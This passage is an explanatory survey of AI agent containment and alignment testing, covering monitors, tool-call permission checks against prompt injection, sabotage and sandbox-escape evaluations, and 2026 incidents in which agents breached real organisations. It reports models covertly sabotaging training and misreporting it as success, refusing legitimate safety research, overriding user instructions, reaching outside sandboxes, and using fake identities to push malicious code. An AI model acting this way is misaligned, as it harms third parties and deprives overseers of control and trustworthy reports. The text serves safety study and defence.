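| The contract does not forbid it | No use of local files and no starting of programs |
| The budget is not used up | No more than 10,000 requests in total |
| Any disclosure goes to an approved place | Reports go only to the operator's dashboard |

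The budget condition adds the cost of the proposed action to the cost of everything before it:

cost of this action + total cost of earlier actions ≤ budget

Unlike a cap on each refund, a budget therefore limits the total.

In the paper's example, a page inside the scope redirects the agent to a site with a similar name. The monitor blocks the next request because the new site is outside the scope. Later, text planted on a page causes the agent to try to send its findings to a stranger, and the monitor blocks that too. It applies the same five conditions whether the agent is confused, hijacked or malicious.

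The central theorem is that the actions the monitor allows satisfy the contract, whatever the agent proposes. The proof is short. An empty record breaks no rule, and the monitor adds an action only if the record will still comply. David and colleagues confirmed the proof with Lean, another proof checker. Most of the difficulty is in meeting their assumption that the monitor receives a correct description of every relevant effect before it happens. A monitor in the operating system, for example, can detect that a program is opening an encrypted connection but not whether the program is fetching a page or submitting a form. To enforce the example contract, the operator has to put the monitor where it can detect that difference.

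David and colleagues treat alignment as "constrained effect execution, not intent inference". This differs considerably from the ordinary meaning, which concerns the goals a model pursues. Their analysis shows that a benign model and a hostile one can produce the same record of effects, in which case no monitor of effects can tell them apart. An agent that does nothing satisfies every contract, although nobody would call it aligned with a client who paid for a security test. A conscientious tester might also break the contract by following a redirect to a site the client plainly owns.

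Enforcing an alignment contract is containment, because it works from outside the model to limit what the agent can do. David and colleagues say that the framework "does not solve agent alignment". There is still a case for the name, since a contract states part of what the operator wants and the monitor makes the whole system comply with that part, which may be all the client cares about. But a customer who sees "alignment contract" in a product description might easily think the seller had examined the model's goals.

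### What undecidability rules out

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues argue in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021) that total containment is impossible in principle. Their proof builds on Alan Turing's 1936 result that no general procedure can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will stop or run forever.

No procedure can determine, for every program, whether running it would harm people. For any program T, we can write a new one that first runs T in isolation and then does something harmful. The new program does harm if and only if T stops. A perfect harm checker could therefore be used to determine whether any program stops, and Turing proved that no procedure can do this. Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligent machine could run any program, and conclude that no procedure could contain it.

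The conclusion depends on their definition of containment, under which a machine is containable if some strategy stops it from acting whenever there is reason to predict harm and lets it act otherwise. Such a strategy has to predict harm correctly every time. A cap on refunds doesn't require predicting harm. The payment software compares the amount with the cap, a step that always finishes, and refuses 101 dollars without working out whether the refund would hurt anyone. *Containment Verification* avoids the problem in a similar way, because its proof is about the small program around the model and involves no analysis of the model.

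Even in the program used for the impossibility proof, the harm comes from one explicit operation, so a monitor that refused that operation would prevent the harm without knowing whether T ever stops. For their contracts, David and colleagues prove that no procedure can determine in advance, for every tool, whether the tool will ever attempt something forbidden, but that a monitor can always judge the attempt when it happens. If the monitor keeps running totals, each check takes no longer late in a session than at the start.

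*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Cambridge research centre CSER, objects instead that the theorem is about arbitrary programs, while engineers routinely verify particular ones. Similarly, people can prove Pythagoras' theorem even though no procedure can settle every mathematical statement. CSER adds that developers could design an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs. This doesn't help much with today's coding agents, which constantly write and run new programs, so a fixed boundary is more useful for them.

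The theorem rules out software that reads any program before it runs and clears all the harmless ones without ever making a mistake. Alfonseca and colleagues accept that approximate methods with some rate of error are possible. A fixed boundary will also block some harmless actions and let some harmful ones through, because harm rarely comes as a single operation that a rule can specify. Only experiments can show how often each error occurs.

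### A test of least privilege on tool calls

Shavit (2026), in *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation*, measured both kinds of mistake for a limit that changes with each task. Before the agent starts, a language model writes a plan from the user's request and the list of available tools. The plan names the tools the task should need, any details the request already settles (such as a recipient) and sometimes the order of the steps. Ordinary software then checks each tool call against the plan in about six millionths of a second. This model isn't given the emails or web pages the agent will read, so text planted in them can't add anything to the plan.

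In one task, a user asks for the names and email addresses of the other people coming to a networking event. The event's description contains a planted instruction to email a stranger, and the unprotected agent obeyed it. The check would have blocked that email because the plan contains only calendar and contact lookups.

For the main results, Shavit applied the check to recorded runs rather than a live agent. The runs came from a May 2024 version of GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a public benchmark with 97 office, travel and banking tasks and 629 attacked runs. He kept 76 of the tasks for the final test. He counted an attack as stopped if the check would have flagged the agent's first malicious call.

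| What the software checks | Attacks that succeed | Harmless tasks with a flagged or blocked call | Harmless tasks with a blocked call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 45.7% | none | none |
| Whether the tool is in the plan | 10.2% | 16.2% | 16.2% |
| The tool and the details of the call | 5.5% | 32.9% | 16.2% |
| Everything, including the order of steps | 3.3% | 40.4% | 31.1% |

The full check removed about 93% of the successful attacks. The plain list of tools alone removed about 78% and interfered with far fewer harmless tasks. Checking the order of steps had the worst tradeoff, since it lowered attack success by only 2.2 percentage points and nearly doubled the share of harmless tasks with a blocked call.

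On average, the plans named about four of the 11 to 28 available tools. In at least 15% of the harmless tasks, the recorded agent needed a tool the plan had left out. Better rules about details or order can't fix this, because the list of tools is already too short.

Shavit recovered some of the lost usefulness by exempting tools that only look up the user's own data. Reading a calendar does no damage unless the agent then writes or sends something, and the software still checks those steps. With this exemption, the check on tools and details blocked a call in 8.8% of harmless tasks, and 4.3% of attacks still reached a harmful step. Fetching web pages can't be exempted as safely, because a web address can carry data out. When Shavit exempted it from the full check, the share of attacks that reached a harmful step rose from 2.0% to 5.8%.

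Recorded runs can't show what an agent would do after a refusal. A hijacked agent might find another way to carry out the attack, so the figures may overstate the protection, and they may also overstate how many harmless tasks are lost, since an agent that hasn't been hijacked might find another way to finish them. Live runs with AgentDojo's own tool filter suggest that fewer tasks may be lost. With this filter, a model chooses the tools beforehand and the agent never sees the rest. Using the same version of GPT-4o, the agent completed 69.7% of harmless tasks with the filter, compared with 67.1% when it had every tool, and 6.5% of attacks succeeded with the filter.

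The age of the agent is a bigger problem for the 93% figure. Shavit also ran a small live pilot with GPT-5.2, a much newer model though no longer OpenAI's latest. The planted text reached the agent in all 20 runs, and the agent never followed it. Since no attacks succeeded, he didn't test whether the check would reduce them. Twenty runs can't rule out a true success rate of around 14%, and the attack was a standard one, not adapted to the model. Still, the 93% applies to an agent that attackers could hijack almost half the time. With a more resistant agent, the check would prevent fewer attacks, and the false alarms would probably remain.

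*Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this dependence on the model by assuming that an attacker already controls the agent completely, then testing whether the rules for the task would still allow the attack. Like Shavit's plans, the rules come from a language model that is given only the request and the tool descriptions, but the rules can also refer to what the agent has found out so far. For example, if the user wants to refund the person who sent money last week, the agent has to list the transactions first, and can then pay only a sender and an amount that appear in the list.

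The rules excluded 93 to 95% of the attacks on AgentDojo. On Toolathlon, a benchmark with longer tasks, they excluded 62 to 85%, about twice as many as a plain list of tools did. Across four models, the share of tasks completed stayed within a few percent of an unrestricted agent's. The loss was probably small partly because Sapien returns its reason for refusing a call, so the agent can try something else, which Shavit's recorded agent could not do.

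Both systems rely on a language model to turn a request into rules. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) treats this translation as an open problem, because ordinary language is ambiguous and no one can directly check that a formal policy captures what the user meant.

### Harm through permitted actions

In Shavit's experiment, the full check let through about 11% of the malicious calls. In the plans, 61% of steps left the details of the call open, often because the agent would only learn them while doing the task. If a task requires sending an email to someone whose address the agent has to look up, the plan must permit sending email, and an attacker may be able to change the recipient. The check was also no better than chance at detecting that a different person had taken over the session, because that person's requests produced new plans and the agent's actions fitted them.

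Some harm comes from combining actions that are acceptable one at a time. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that is allowed to read a confidential inventory, copy files and upload a status report to an outside website. If the agent copies the inventory into the report, the next upload leaks it, even though the upload command is the same as before. The Tether system runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system and observes which files and connections the command uses. After the copying step, it marks the report as sensitive and then refuses the upload.

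Sistla and colleagues report that Tether blocked every attack within its scope in two sets of coding tasks, and wrongly blocked 2.3% and 5.0% of the harmless runs. The scope leaves out attacks that work through systems Tether can't trace, such as a database, and attacks that break no rule about where data may go.

A set of permissions can also fail to protect a wider condition. Suppose a shop wants no customer to get back more than they paid. One rule allows refunds up to the purchase price, and another allows store credit up to the same amount. An agent that gives both in full for one order follows each rule but breaks the condition. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) points out that anyone who relies on permissions has to show that every permitted call preserves the condition. It proposes instead that the agent supply a proof with each call, showing that the condition will still hold afterwards.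 This would catch the double payment, but only if someone had written the condition down.

Harm in the content of an agent's work is much harder to exclude. A coding agent with permission to edit a project can add a function with a subtle security flaw. An assistant that can only read documents can write a misleading summary, and a manager may act on it. Removing these permissions would prevent the harm but also the work. Sistla and colleagues conclude that no formal guardrail can stop such attacks without sacrificing usefulness, and *Containment Verification* excludes truthfulness and deception from its guarantee. Lampson could expect the customer of a bad service to notice wrong outputs, but flawed code may pass its tests and stay in use for years.

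The user can also cause the harm. If a user asks an agent to delete the wrong file, Sapien allows the deletion because it is part of the task. A vague request leads to broad rules, which may permit harmful calls. Tiffany and colleagues suggest a separate step in which the user confirms unusual or risky actions. Sapien can also check some content by querying another language model for a yes or no answer, for instance on whether an email faithfully summarises a document. The researchers describe this check as a best-effort measure. It depends on a model's judgement, so it does not provide the kind of guarantee that a payment cap does.

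## Controlled tests of what agents try to do

An agent with limited permissions can still misuse the ones it has. To find out how a model behaves when it could do harm, researchers run alignment assessments, in which they give it an opportunity to misbehave and record whether it does. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models for both capability and alignment, and its *Investigating models for misalignment* describes alignment testing as a much harder scientific problem than capability testing. Testers need only one success to show that a model can do something, but even a hundred refusals don't rule out that it will.

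### How an alignment assessment works

Researchers first write a scenario that gives the agent a role, some tools, a task and a chance to do something the user or developer wouldn't want. Most of the scenario can be simulated. In Petri, an open-source testing tool from Anthropic, a second model called the evaluator plays the user and makes up the result of every tool call. If the tested model tries to open a file, for example, the evaluator writes the file's contents. Because the tool calls don't affect real systems, researchers can stage situations that would be rare or dangerous in practice.

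The model then acts in the scenario many times, because its behaviour varies from run to run. Petri's evaluator can also go back to an earlier point in a conversation and try another approach, for instance after a refusal. A single run may therefore contain several versions of the same conversation, and the results depend on which versions the researchers count. If a model remarks that this looks like a test in the first of two versions but not in the second, the run shows awareness of a test when a remark in any version is enough, but not when only the last version counts. AISI's researchers calculate both figures, along with an average over all versions.

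Finally, another model grades each transcript against a description of good and bad conduct, and people check at least some of the grades. The graders look at the agent's actions and, if available, the reasoning it wrote before acting. The reasoning can help distinguish a mistake from a deliberate act, which may look the same from the actions alone, but it doesn't always reflect what led to the action.

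### AISI's test for sabotage of safety research

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5 would sabotage research meant to make AI safer. Newer models have since overtaken all four. In each scenario, the model worked as a coding assistant inside an AI company and had to help change, improve or monitor an AI model. If it objected to the change, it could do the work badly on purpose.

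The researchers varied four factors: the purpose of the research, the kind of work, whether the research aimed to change the tested model itself or another AI, and whether a user was present. The purpose might be to make a model less inclined to preserve itself, or an ordinary one such as improving its mathematics. The work might be writing training data or summarising experimental results. By changing one factor at a time, the researchers found which ones affected the model's behaviour.

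Souly and colleagues found no confirmed sabotage by any of the four models. The automatic grader flagged a small share of runs, but every flagged run that people reviewed was a false alarm, usually because the model had a reasonable justification for a second-best choice. There was no real sabotage to calibrate the grader on, so it is hard to know how much it would have missed. Sonnet 4.5, one of the models under test, was the evaluator throughout, so the assessment was not fully independent of Anthropic's models.

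Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 often refused to help with the research. The purpose of the research affected refusals most, while whether the tested model was the one to be changed made no overall difference. In some refusals, the model defended models' right to preserve themselves. In others, it objected to taking part in its own training, or to making such a far-reaching change without human approval. When no user was present, both models often used the tool for submitting finished work without having attempted the task. Sonnet 4.5 also refused to help AISI's staff format some text for the study, because the research involved deception.

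Refusals like these can obstruct legitimate safety research, but at least the researchers know the work hasn't been done. If a model secretly sabotaged the work, they would rely on faulty results. Souly and colleagues acknowledge that their tests might miss a model that commits sabotage only when it is confident nobody will notice.

### What 300 trials without a failure would show

Even a large number of clean trials leaves room for failures. Suppose researchers put a model through 300 independent trials and it never misbehaves. The probability of that result depends on the true failure rate:

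chance of no failures in 300 trials = (1 − failure rate)³⁰⁰

If the true failure rate were 1%, the chance of a model passing all 300 trials would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. At the usual 95% confidence level, the result therefore rules out only failure rates above about 1%. Dividing three by the number of clean trials approximates this limit. To bring it down to one in 10,000, the researchers would need about 30,000 trials without a failure.

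The test result is consistent with a 1% failure rate, at which an agent that meets 50,000 such situations a month would fail 500 times. The calculation also applies only to situations like those in the trials. If all 300 trials were runs of one scenario about safety research, they would provide little evidence about how the model handles a customer's bank details. A proof that covers every possible action leaves no such uncertainty, as long as its assumptions hold.

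### Evaluation awareness

The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use, which may not hold if the model recognizes that it is being tested (evaluation awareness). Souly and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in two ways. First, they searched the transcripts for any mention of a possible test. The early Opus 4.5 mentioned one in 12.7% of cases when it answered without written reasoning and 17.1% with it. The figures for Sonnet 4.5 were 26.5% and 36.3%. Mentioning a possible test doesn't mean the model believed it was in one, and the models often raised the possibility and then treated the situation as real. GPT-5 never mentioned a test, but the researchers couldn't see its full reasoning.

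They also asked models directly to tell tests from real work. They took records of AISI staff using Claude Code and had the evaluator re-create the same tasks in simulation. When shown one real session and one simulated one, most models did worse than chance at picking out the simulation, and the best was right 62% of the time, so the simulated surroundings were fairly convincing. But the models could reliably distinguish the sabotage scenarios from the staff's everyday work, and they often cited in their reasoning how sensitive and high-stakes the tasks were. The staff's work had not included requests like helping to make a model less attached to its own survival.

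A model's suspicion that it is being tested may do less damage to a test when it comes from the task itself than when it comes from a clumsy simulation. If an AI company really gave the model such a task, the model might also suspect a test and behave as it did in the simulation. This argument works only if real tasks resemble the staged ones, so it offers less reassurance about situations that no researcher thought to stage.

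The problem has grown with newer models. Anthropic's researchers now also look for awareness in a model's internal activity, where it can show up even if the model never mentions a test. In 43% of the audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, they found signs that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice, compared with between 32% and 36% for three slightly older models. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much the awareness changes behaviour, or in which direction. A model that suspects a test might behave better to pass it, or take more liberties because it thinks nobody can get hurt.

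METR (2026), an independent evaluation group, raised a related concern in its review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6. It disagreed mainly about how sensitive the alignment assessment was. METR thought the model's awareness of being evaluated might have weakened the results, and it pointed to some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed.

### Anthropic's search for misconduct

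In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, a study for Anthropic, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) set out to find failures rather than estimate how common they are. They wrote scenarios, ran them with Petri, read the transcripts and revised the scenarios until they had a clear case of misconduct. Then they ran the finished scenario 20 times with each model, and a GPT-5.5 judge sorted the runs by outcome.

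In one scenario, an agent works on a fictional project that trains a model to lose some of its internal representations, including those connected with introspection. The agent has objected, and the project's leader has overruled it. In the main example, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly made a change that kept the training from having any effect, then reported the run as a success. It had reasoned that if it cancelled the job openly, the team would probably restart it. It admitted the change only when the leader asked directly whether anything was missing from its summary.

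Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the training in 19 of its 20 runs, covertly in 11 of them. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, acted covertly once. The other ten models never acted covertly in their 200 runs, but each blocked or altered the work without permission in 2 to 13 of its 20 runs and told the team about it.

Lynch and colleagues warn against treating these numbers as frequencies. They were looking for failures, and they adjusted the scenario mainly while testing Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Another model's low rate may only mean that nobody found the version that would provoke it. Twenty runs are also too few to rank models. By the researchers' statistical method, 11 covert cases in 20 are consistent with a true rate of about 34% to 74%, and a model with none in 20 could still have a rate of up to about 16%. Even an exact rate would apply only to this one dispute.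 Predicting how often an agent will sabotage real work would also require knowing how often such disputes arise, which the experiment doesn't measure.

Evaluation awareness also complicates the result. Gemini 3.1 Pro mentioned a possible test in 12 of its 20 runs, more than any other model. It covertly sabotaged the training in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8. These similar proportions are weak evidence that suspecting a test didn't cause the sabotage, but the model may have suspected a test in runs where it didn't mention one.

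In another scenario, GPT-5.5 works on the laptop of a fictional founder who is closing a startup. In one run, it sent investors a payout figure that the company's lawyer had not approved. When the founder later asked it to remove a $35,000 payment to the founder from a spreadsheet, it did so, and it refused only when asked to rewrite the board's minutes. In a second run, it recognised the problem and declined to send the figure. In a third, it sent the figure, found stronger evidence of fraud, and warned the investors while the founder was away, although the founder had told it to stop acting.

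The same model in the same scenario helped with a fraud, refused to help and exposed it. Lynch and colleagues call helping "harmful compliance", and they class exposing the fraud as agentic misalignment because the agent acted on its own motives against the user's instructions. Many people would sympathise with an agent that exposes fraud, so the grade depends heavily on the standard the researchers apply. For the sabotage case, they referred to the principles Anthropic publishes for Claude, because Google has published nothing comparable for Gemini. The covert sabotage is clearly wrong under those principles, but the more sympathetic cases are harder to grade without knowing what the developer intended.

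### Siren and conduct at a gap in the sandbox

*Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes a test of a narrower kind of conduct, sandbox escape. Siren gives a model a routine task inside a sandbox that Anthropic has deliberately weakened. Something that would help finish the task, such as a file or a credential, is outside the sandbox. The instructions may add a deadline or stress the consequences of failure, but they never give the model permission to leave. A second, secure sandbox surrounds the weakened one to keep the test away from real systems, according to the WIRED report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Created a Honeypot To Lure AI Agents Into Misbehaving* (2026).

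Anthropic ran six Claude models through more than 1,700 scenarios in 26 weakened sandboxes, without the safeguards in its released products. According to the Chinese news report *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026), the grading separates three levels of conduct: the agent reaches or tries to reach outside the sandbox, uses what it finds there, or uses it in a way that no reasonable reading of the task would allow. The distinction matters because an agent that looks outside for a missing file hasn't necessarily done anything its user would mind.

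*Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the Claude 5.5 models and Mythos 5.2 reached outside the sandbox in 21% to 32% of cases, but misused what they found in only 0.6% to 1.6% of scenarios. The misuse rate was 12.7% for the older Mythos 5.1 and 25.8% for Mythos 5. O'Rahilly told WIRED that additional training on staying within the rules could be a driving factor in the improvement, but Anthropic hasn't fully established the cause. He also said other experiments suggest that Claude behaves more responsibly when it believes a situation is real, though this is the developer's own assessment. If it is true here, Siren overstates the problem for Claude.

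Small changes to the instructions had a large effect. When the researchers told the models what kind of sandbox they were in and listed six rules, including one to stop and report when a task needed something they didn't have, the models reached outside it 68% to 96% less often. For the recent models, the rate fell to about 2% or lower. Removing the deadlines and warnings changed the rate by at most 6 percentage points. But removing text that gave the model broad authority over its machine, or that told it to search thoroughly, lowered the rate by 23 to 26 points in five of the six models. A deployer who writes such text to get better work from an agent may also be encouraging it to leave the sandbox.

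Giving models a tool for reporting a weak sandbox also helped, since they could then do something other than exploit the weakness or abandon the task. With the rules, the reporting tool and Claude Code's auto mode in place, the models reached outside in no more than 3.7% of scenarios. Misuse fell to zero in five models and to 0.1% in Mythos 5. According to Free Press Journal's *Jensen Huang Bets On AI Agents*, two models completed about 9% fewer tasks as a result.

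These figures don't measure how strong any sandbox is, because Anthropic put the gaps there itself. Whether an agent gets out of a real sandbox depends on two things:

chance of getting out = chance that there is a gap the agent can find × chance that it goes through

Siren puts a gap in the sandbox and measures how the agent behaves when it encounters the gap. Even the model that reached outside in 32% of scenarios would stay inside a sandbox that had no gaps. But a model that goes through a gap only 1% of the time would still escape about once in every hundred equally tempting tasks where a gap exists. Ordinary tasks are usually less tempting, so neither percentage is a prediction of how often agents escape in daily use.

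Faisal concludes that clear rules do more than any containment barrier, a lesson he attributes to Anthropic. Siren can't support that comparison because it had no intact barriers to compare the rules with. A rule in the prompt also leaves the gap in containment open to the next model, or to an attacker who takes control of the current one. 杨 reports that Anthropic itself says these measures don't replace configuring the sandbox correctly and fixing its flaws.

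### Agents with permitted internet access

In July 2026, AISI saw misconduct that didn't involve a gap. Its *Incident Report* (2026), published in August, describes a test of hacking ability in which agents had to solve a security challenge on a simulated network. AISI ran the challenge 122 times with seven models. It gave the agents internet access on purpose, partly so that they could download tools, and switched off the developers' filters against hacking.

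In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions aimed at real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in one of its 35 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to pressure the person who had to approve it. That person refused. AISI has found no resulting real-world harm, but says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

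No agent broke out of AISI's sandbox or tried to, as Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* also emphasises. The sandbox protected AISI's other systems as intended. The agents could reach the internet without exploiting a flaw, so their misconduct lay entirely in how they used the access they had.

AISI attributes this partly to the agents' persistence with a hard task and partly to how it designed the test. In some runs, an error in the instructions made the challenge look impossible to solve legitimately, but agents also misbehaved in runs without that error. Nobody had told them not to deceive people or misuse the internet, because such instructions hadn't seemed necessary with earlier models.

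Ten in 122 is about 8%, but it is not a reliable estimate of how often this would happen again. Most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort. One agent also left accounts and messages online that later agents found and used, so the runs were not independent trials.

AISI can't yet tell when the agents knew they were dealing with real people. An agent that thought the whole internet was part of the exercise would have made a dangerous mistake without meaning to deceive anyone real. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) announced a similar assessment of AISI's Mythos 5 transcripts. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that by October, Anthropic and AISI agreed that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested, but disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of improved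 training or because they recognised the test.

AISI's remedies don't depend on the answer. It now requires staff to justify internet access for each test, and it is adding finer network controls and monitoring that can block an action as it happens. In July, the first alert came from general security software that detected unusual traffic leaving a test machine. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour, but the misconduct had begun three days earlier.

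## The Claude evaluation incidents of 2026

AISI connected its agents to the internet on purpose. In four other incidents, which Anthropic disclosed in July and September 2026, Claude models got into the systems of real organisations through an internet connection that nobody knew was there. Anthropic's prompts told the models that they had no internet access, but the test environment, which an outside partner had built, was open to the internet. Anthropic later published separate accounts of what was wrong with the limits and what was wrong with the models, so readers can compare what the two kinds of assessment found in the same events.

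### The search and the four incidents

All four incidents happened in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a target machine and retrieve a piece of hidden information, the flag. Anthropic uses these exercises to measure a model's hacking ability before releasing it, so it switches off the filters that normally block hacking. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began looking for incidents after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped from a test environment. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude might have had internet access and found three incidents, all involving environments from one partner, Irregular.

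Anthropic found the fourth incident in August, while gathering transcripts for an outside review by METR. It noticed a group of runs with internet access that the July search had missed, and one of them contained the incident, which dated from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. A first scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million of them, about 2%, and Claude reviewed those. Anthropic reports that this search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

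| Model | What it reached | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Administrator access to a third party's system, more credentials, and one person's private information | The model used up its token budget |
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | A real company's credentials and user records, including several hundred rows of live data; in one run it also deleted a user account | In the most aggressive run, the company's server stopped responding |
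| Claude Mythos 5 | 15 outside systems that installed a malicious package it had published, then one security company's live database | The session timed out while the model was preparing another package |
| Internal research model | One company's system, from which it downloaded files | The model recognised a real company and stopped |

Anthropic believes that all 15 systems in the Mythos 5 incident belonged to security companies that install new packages to check them for malware. The public registry where the model had published the package removed it in less than an hour, one of the few outside checks that worked. The two organisations that Anthropic reached in July had not noticed the intrusions, and Anthropic took about seven months to discover the one from January.

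### The containment finding

None of the models had to break out of its environment to reach the internet. Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other about internet access, and neither had tested whether the environment was closed. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) concludes that the company had been relying largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. Anthropic also believes that the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. This is a safe conclusion for models that only used an open connection, but a model in an isolated environment might have looked for a flaw in the isolation, as OpenAI's models did.

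Several other checks could have caught the mistake. The runs involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work, long enough for a live monitor to alert someone, but Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts afterwards. The prompts also set no limits on where the models could look for the flag. They falsely stated that there was no internet access, but did not tell the models to stay off the internet. Anthropic has since given outside testers a set of rules, including one to phrase boundaries as instructions.

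In the January incident, the harness also failed. The early Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its own target, which made the exercise impossible. It recognised this and tried to end the task, but the command didn't work because of another configuration error. The model tried to give up seven more times during the run. Between those attempts it kept looking for the flag and ended up in a third party's system.

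In April 2026, Anthropic began a company-wide effort that redirected roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. As a result, its computing clusters now block all outgoing traffic by default. But the company admits that this work missed evaluations, especially those run in other organisations' environments. An auditor who examined only Anthropic's own infrastructure could have rated its security highly while its models were attacking third parties from a partner's machines.

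After the incidents, Anthropic built a classifier that blocks an action if the model seems to be probing the test environment's limits or has unexpectedly reached the internet. Anthropic also checked transcripts from recent internal evaluations and found no case in which a model had broken through its sandbox to reach outside resources. It did find that models had used various configuration errors, but none of these led to the compromise of an outside system.

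### What the models believed

In July, Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". It reasoned that the prompts had misinformed the models, which then, arguably reasonably, mistook real systems for parts of a simulation. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* similarly says that the model believed an environment that had accidentally misled it.

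Anthropic has withdrawn its version of that claim. It had based the claim on the models' written reasoning, in which they often called the internet a simulation, and it now accepts that it relied too heavily on what Claude said it believed. In its September assessment, Anthropic identifies two alignment problems. One is biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing. The other is recklessness, a tendency to keep working on the task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic found no sign that any of the models had a goal beyond the exercise or tried to hide what it had done.

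The evidence of biased reasoning is strongest for Mythos 5. Researchers showed each tool result from its run, without the rest of the transcript, to separate copies of the model. The copies judged that 79% of the results probably came from real systems, so the model could evidently recognise the signs when it had no task to finish. During the run, it clearly recognised a result as a sign of the real internet in only three cases, about 1% of its actions. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the researchers asked the copies directly, while the model in the run could ignore the question and did so 27% of the time. But in 72% of cases it described the results as part of the simulation.

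### Replaying the runs with changes

Anthropic used resampling to find out what had influenced the models' actions. Researchers cut off a recorded run shortly before an important decision, then let the model continue from there many times. For some continuations, they first edited the transcript, for instance by adding evidence that a website was real. Another model graded the continuations. Since the rest of the transcript stayed the same, the edit probably caused any consistent difference between the two sets of continuations.

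If Mythos 5 had attacked only because it thought the internet was simulated, evidence to the contrary should have made it stop. The researchers tested this by adding realistic details at the point where the model was about to commit to publishing the package. With these details, the model said the target might be real in about 88% of continuations, up from about 11%, but it still acted outside its sandbox about 45% of the time, the same as without them.

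One further edit partly supports the July explanation. When a line in the transcript stated outright that a machine was on the public internet, Mythos 5 never went ahead with its original plan, although in 22% of continuations it looked for a simulated way to publish the package. It did respond to certainty, then, but needed far more of it than a careful person would before giving up a harmful plan.

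Opus 4.7 had a different problem. During the run, it already acknowledged in its reasoning that the company was real, but it assumed the company was part of the exercise.

| Change to the transcript | Continuations in which Opus 4.7 accessed the company's system |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| Evidence that the business was genuine | 67% |
| A notice from the system that access was not permitted | 23%, nearly all of it only reading |
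| A note from the operator that access was prohibited | 0% |

A clear statement of scope in the prompt would probably have prevented the Opus 4.7 incident, even with the connection open. When the researchers asked the model whether it had authorisation, it said yes in 75% of samples. When they then asked who had given the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model always conceded that it had no authorisation.

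The internal research model had given Anthropic some grounds for optimism in July, because it was the newest of the three and had stopped by itself. But when researchers replayed its run from the moment it recognised the company, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If every further ten actions brought a fresh and independent 5.5% chance, the chance of stopping within a hundred actions would be

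1 − (1 − 0.055)¹⁰ ≈ 43%

Anthropic doesn't know whether the chances are independent. A model that has decided once to continue may be more likely to do so again, and might then never stop. When researchers told the same model that it could end an impossible task without penalty, it did so every time, within four turns of its target disappearing.

Resampling can exaggerate a model's tendencies because each continuation starts from a transcript in which the model is already pursuing a bad plan. Anthropic found signs that a model is more likely to continue a plan it has already started. A reminder to stay within the scope of the task stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays when it was the last thing the model read, but in 40% when the model had taken three more turns since the reminder. A boundary stated only in the opening prompt may therefore have lost much of its influence hours later.

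The researchers also examined the models' internal activity for signs of doubts that were missing from the written reasoning. They found some hints in Mythos 5 but consider them inconclusive, because one of their tools can produce made-up explanations and the other only scores single words.

### The replication

Seven runs are too few to show how strong these tendencies are, so Anthropic recreated parts of the incidents with its internal version of the testing tool Petri. The models faced a capture-the-flag exercise that they could solve only by going outside the permitted scope. Anthropic counted a run as severely harmful if the model faked an identity, planted something malicious, deceived a person or broke into a third party's system.

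Mythos 5 did at least one of these things in 82% of 150 runs. Two newer models, both since superseded, did much better, with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. But both did worse than two older models, so the figures don't show steady progress across generations. Opus 4.7, which had attacked a real company in four runs, was severely harmful in 22%, and the released Opus 4.6 in 21%. Anthropic cautions that the exact order of the models depends on details of the automated test, but Mythos 5 was clearly unusually bad.

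The percentages can't be used to predict how often such harm would occur in real use, because the evaluator model that ran the simulation actively tried to provoke misconduct, and nobody knows how often real users give agents impossible tasks with unclear limits. In every harmful run, the tested model had also correctly said that at least part of the situation was fake. Anthropic still considers the results worrying because a model can't always tell a simulation from the real world, so one that causes harm when it believes it is in a simulation may also cause real harm by mistake.

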